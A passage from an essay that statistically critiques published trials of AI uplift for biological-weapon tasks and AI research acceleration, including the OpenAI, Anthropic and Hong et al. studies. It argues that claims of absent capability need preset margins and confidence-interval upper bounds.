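Marcus also argued from the experts' high scores. On all five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the stronger ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, every task would tend to favor that group. The chance of such a consistent result is therefore higher than 1 in 32.

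On one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score, compared with one of 25 without it. Marcus said one possible reading was that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to more than 30, so the result neither shows a 4-fold uplift nor rules out a 30-fold one. Marcus presented it as a reason to run a larger trial with a single preregistered test, which seems right.

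Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organizations had overstated their results. RAND tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI tested whether they could find information, but neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He also pointed out that the same differences in score might have been significant with many more participants.

OpenAI called an uplift of 0.88 points mild, while Marcus wrote "That's a lot". A larger trial would not have settled the disagreement, because no one had defended a margin beforehand.

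### Anthropic's margin of 2.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial with numerical limits. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used ordinary internet resources. The other groups could also use one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

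Anthropic wrote that uplift of 5-fold or more would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. The hazard threshold is therefore 5 and the margin is 2.8, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 to allow for what the test might miss. Anthropic attributes both to a threat analysis, but its account of the trial doesn't include the calculation or the date the company set the numbers. The company considered written plans a much weaker proxy than real work but applied similar limits to them to be conservative.

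The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach the level that requires stronger safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to that level to rule out that it had reached it.

Both averages are below 2.8, but the card does not give an interval for the ratios. It lists the scores as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13% but does not define the number after the ±, which could be the spread of individual scores, half the width of a 95% interval, or a standard error. The table shows the 95% interval for the uplift under each reading, assuming nine people per group and a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio.

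| Meaning of "±" | Claude Sonnet 4 (observed 1.70) | Claude Opus 4 (observed 2.53) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.7 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

Opus 4 fails at the 2.8 margin under every reading of the undefined symbol, so Anthropic's decision to add safeguards agrees with the absence rule. Sonnet 4 passes only under the first reading, so whether the trial supports the claim about Sonnet 4 depends on what the symbol means. The approximation is rough with groups this small, and more careful methods for a ratio of averages give higher upper limits. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version of the model, which Anthropic said was probably less capable than the final one.

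The trial also could not have shown 5-fold uplift, the hazard threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only 4 times that. The 2.8-fold margin corresponds to a score of 70%, which a group could reach, and the group with Opus 4 was 7 points short of it.

Every participant in the trial had at least one critical failure, and a single one might ruin a real attempt. But a group of 8 to 10 people with no flawless plans is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of flawless plans as high as 26% to 31%.

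Anthropic also tested the same capability with two long virology tasks, which the models did without human help. It had set limits of 50% for ruling the capability out and 80% for ruling it in, and scores between the two called for further evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the limits, but the card says only that the model stayed below 80%. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Sonnet 4 did better than experts on 17, and the limit was 27. The upper end of the interval for 17 out of 33 is about 69%, well below the 82% that 27 represents, so this test does support absence. Anthropic warned, however, that the human marking of these questions was unreliable.

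The evidence on Sonnet 4 was mixed, and Anthropic based its decision on judgment across many tests. That may have been reasonable, but it is different from showing that each upper bound was below a margin, which Anthropic seems to promise in its stated limits.

The claim became harder to make for later models. By the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic was instead claiming the absence of capabilities at the next threshold, which covers novel weapons.

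### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether novices would succeed at a laboratory bench, which written plans cannot show. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet with AI models and 76 to use the internet without them. The models were the best available at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers blocking answers. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from June to August 2025.

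The researchers registered the design and the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. The trial tested for superiority and had no margin.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" but brought a modest performance benefit.

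The upper limit of 2.62 excludes 3-fold uplift, the hazard threshold in the invented novice example, but is above the 1.85 margin. With the example's allowances for elicitation and transfer, uplift on the real task could be as high as 2.62 × 1.3 × 1.25 = 4.3-fold. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with AI raising the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

The exclusion of 3-fold uplift also depends on a single person's result, because the upper limit would have been about 3.1 if five people with AI had finished instead of four.

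The trial was too small because nearly everyone found the tasks harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, Hong and colleagues put the trial's power at about 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Showing that uplift is below 2-fold from a 6.6% baseline would take about 460 people per group, even if the AI gave no help.

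#### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. This analysis was post hoc (not planned before they saw the results). For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Both analyses have an upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence.

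This estimate also excludes 3-fold uplift but not 2-fold uplift. If the plausible values follow a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed shape for ratios, the probability that uplift exceeds 3-fold is about 1%, that it exceeds 2-fold about 13%, and that it exceeds 1.85-fold about 19%. This distribution closely reproduces the reported 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. A developer with a 1.85-fold margin would need the 19% figure to be at most 2.5%.

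The 1.42 figure is an average for a single task. For completing the three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The upper limit is tighter but still doesn't exclude 2-fold uplift. The authors chose the model after seeing the data, which raises the question of how many others they tried. They report that the alternatives gave broadly similar pooled results, though the estimates for individual tasks differed.

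#### What the trial could detect

On one task, keeping cells alive in culture, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The ratio is 1.25, with a 95% interval of about 0.97 to 1.6 by the same approximation as before. The interval lies well below the 1.85 margin, but no model could have reached that margin, because even 100% success with AI would give a ratio of only 1.81 (100 / 55.3).

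The result is less reassuring when measured in odds. AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, and the data are compatible with a factor as high as 3.5. On a task that 5% of people can do unaided, multiplying the odds by 3.5 would mean roughly 3-fold uplift. So if AI multiplies the odds equally on easy and hard tasks, the result on the easy task, which seemed to exclude even 1.85-fold uplift, would not exclude a hazardous amount of help with a harder one.

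Some features of the trial may have shrunk the difference between the groups. In the AI group, 40% of people never uploaded an image for analysis, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or attended too few sessions as failures, whether or not AI would have helped them. Among the 128 who stayed, success in cell culture was 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference. This suggests the trial could detect moderate help on a common outcome, but it had no positive control for the rare one.

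The partial results also favor AI. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the models giving no help, though it is compatible with the help being less than 3-fold.

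The authors warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The data cover novices who had four hours of training in using AI and worked with models released by August 2025. More practiced users might get more out of the same models.

Claude Opus 4 was also available in this trial, alongside other models. It raised scores on written plans 2.53-fold, while the whole set of models raised success on a typical laboratory task an estimated 1.42-fold. The laboratory effect may be smaller because written tests overstate practical help, in which case they would not need a transfer allowance above 1. But the intervals overlap heavily, the participants differed, and the written trial measured average marks while the laboratory trial measured completed tasks. This comparison alone is not enough to set a transfer allowance.

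### A claim with a number: research speed

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained 2-fold AI-driven acceleration of the company's research. The number 2 comes from the threshold itself, but the claim still needs an upper bound on the acceleration that is below 2, and preferably below a somewhat smaller margin.

Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling relative to both the pace the company would expect without AI and its own past record. Ruling out either doubling is enough to show that a model is below the threshold. The company can't observe its pace without AI, because nobody can run a copy of the company without AI for a year, but it can compare its current pace with its past record.

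Suppose a company tests a new model every month on an index that used to rise by 1 point a month, and each score has a random error of about 2 points. These numbers are invented. The company fits a straight line to the recent scores, and the uncertainty of the slope shrinks as months go by.

| Months of data | Upper limit if the pace is unchanged | Upper limit if the pace is 1.5 times the old one |
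|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

If the pace of progress is unchanged, the company needs about six months of data to exclude a doubling. If progress is 1.5 times as fast, it needs about ten months. A finding of no sustained acceleration therefore mostly describes the past half year or more. If AI doubled the pace two months ago, the company could not yet detect it with this method. The index also has to keep measuring progress at its upper end, where tests tend to run out of difficult tasks.

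The share of project time that AI does not speed up also puts an upper bound on the speedup of the whole project. If AI makes coding four times as fast and coding takes up half of a project, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of its former time, which makes it 1.6 times as fast. However fast AI codes, the project cannot go more than twice as fast while the other half of the work takes as long as before. If people spend 60% of a project waiting for training runs and doing work that AI does not speed up, the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times as fast. A company could measure that share and publish it with its uncertainty.

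This reasoning fails if researchers change how they work, for example by replacing a few slow experiments with many quick ones. It also covers only speed, and AI could accelerate progress by helping researchers choose better experiments even if each one takes just as long. Still, an outsider could check a measured share much more easily than a general statement that the company has seen no doubling.

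The comparison with the past also narrows the claim. If progress from other sources halved and AI only made up the difference, the claim would still be true, even though half of the progress depended on AI.

The table lists the studies, and its last column gives the upper end of each study's 95% interval. This is the smallest margin at which the data could support a claim of absence.

| Study | Observed result | Authors' conclusion | Margin in advance | Upper limit |
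|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues: 12 teams, plans marked out of 9 | −0.22 points | Planning is beyond the models | None | +0.8 for both models, +2.0 for model A |
| OpenAI: 50 experts, answers marked out of 10 | +0.88 points | At most a mild uplift | None | No more than about +1.9 |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, 8 to 10 people per group | 1.70-fold | Below the threshold | 2.8-fold, date not stated | 2.5 to 5.3, depending on the meaning of "±" |
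| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, 8 to 10 people per group | 2.53-fold | Cannot rule it out | 2.8-fold, date not stated | 3.7 to 7.6, depending on the meaning of "±" |
| Hong and colleagues: 153 novices, three core tasks | 0.79-fold | No substantial increase | None | 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues: pooled estimate for a typical task | 1.42-fold | Modest benefit | None, and the analysis was post hoc | 2.62 |
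| Anthropic: research speed, Claude Opus 5.5 card | No sustained doubling | Below the threshold | Threshold of 2-fold | Needs an upper bound on the pace of progress |
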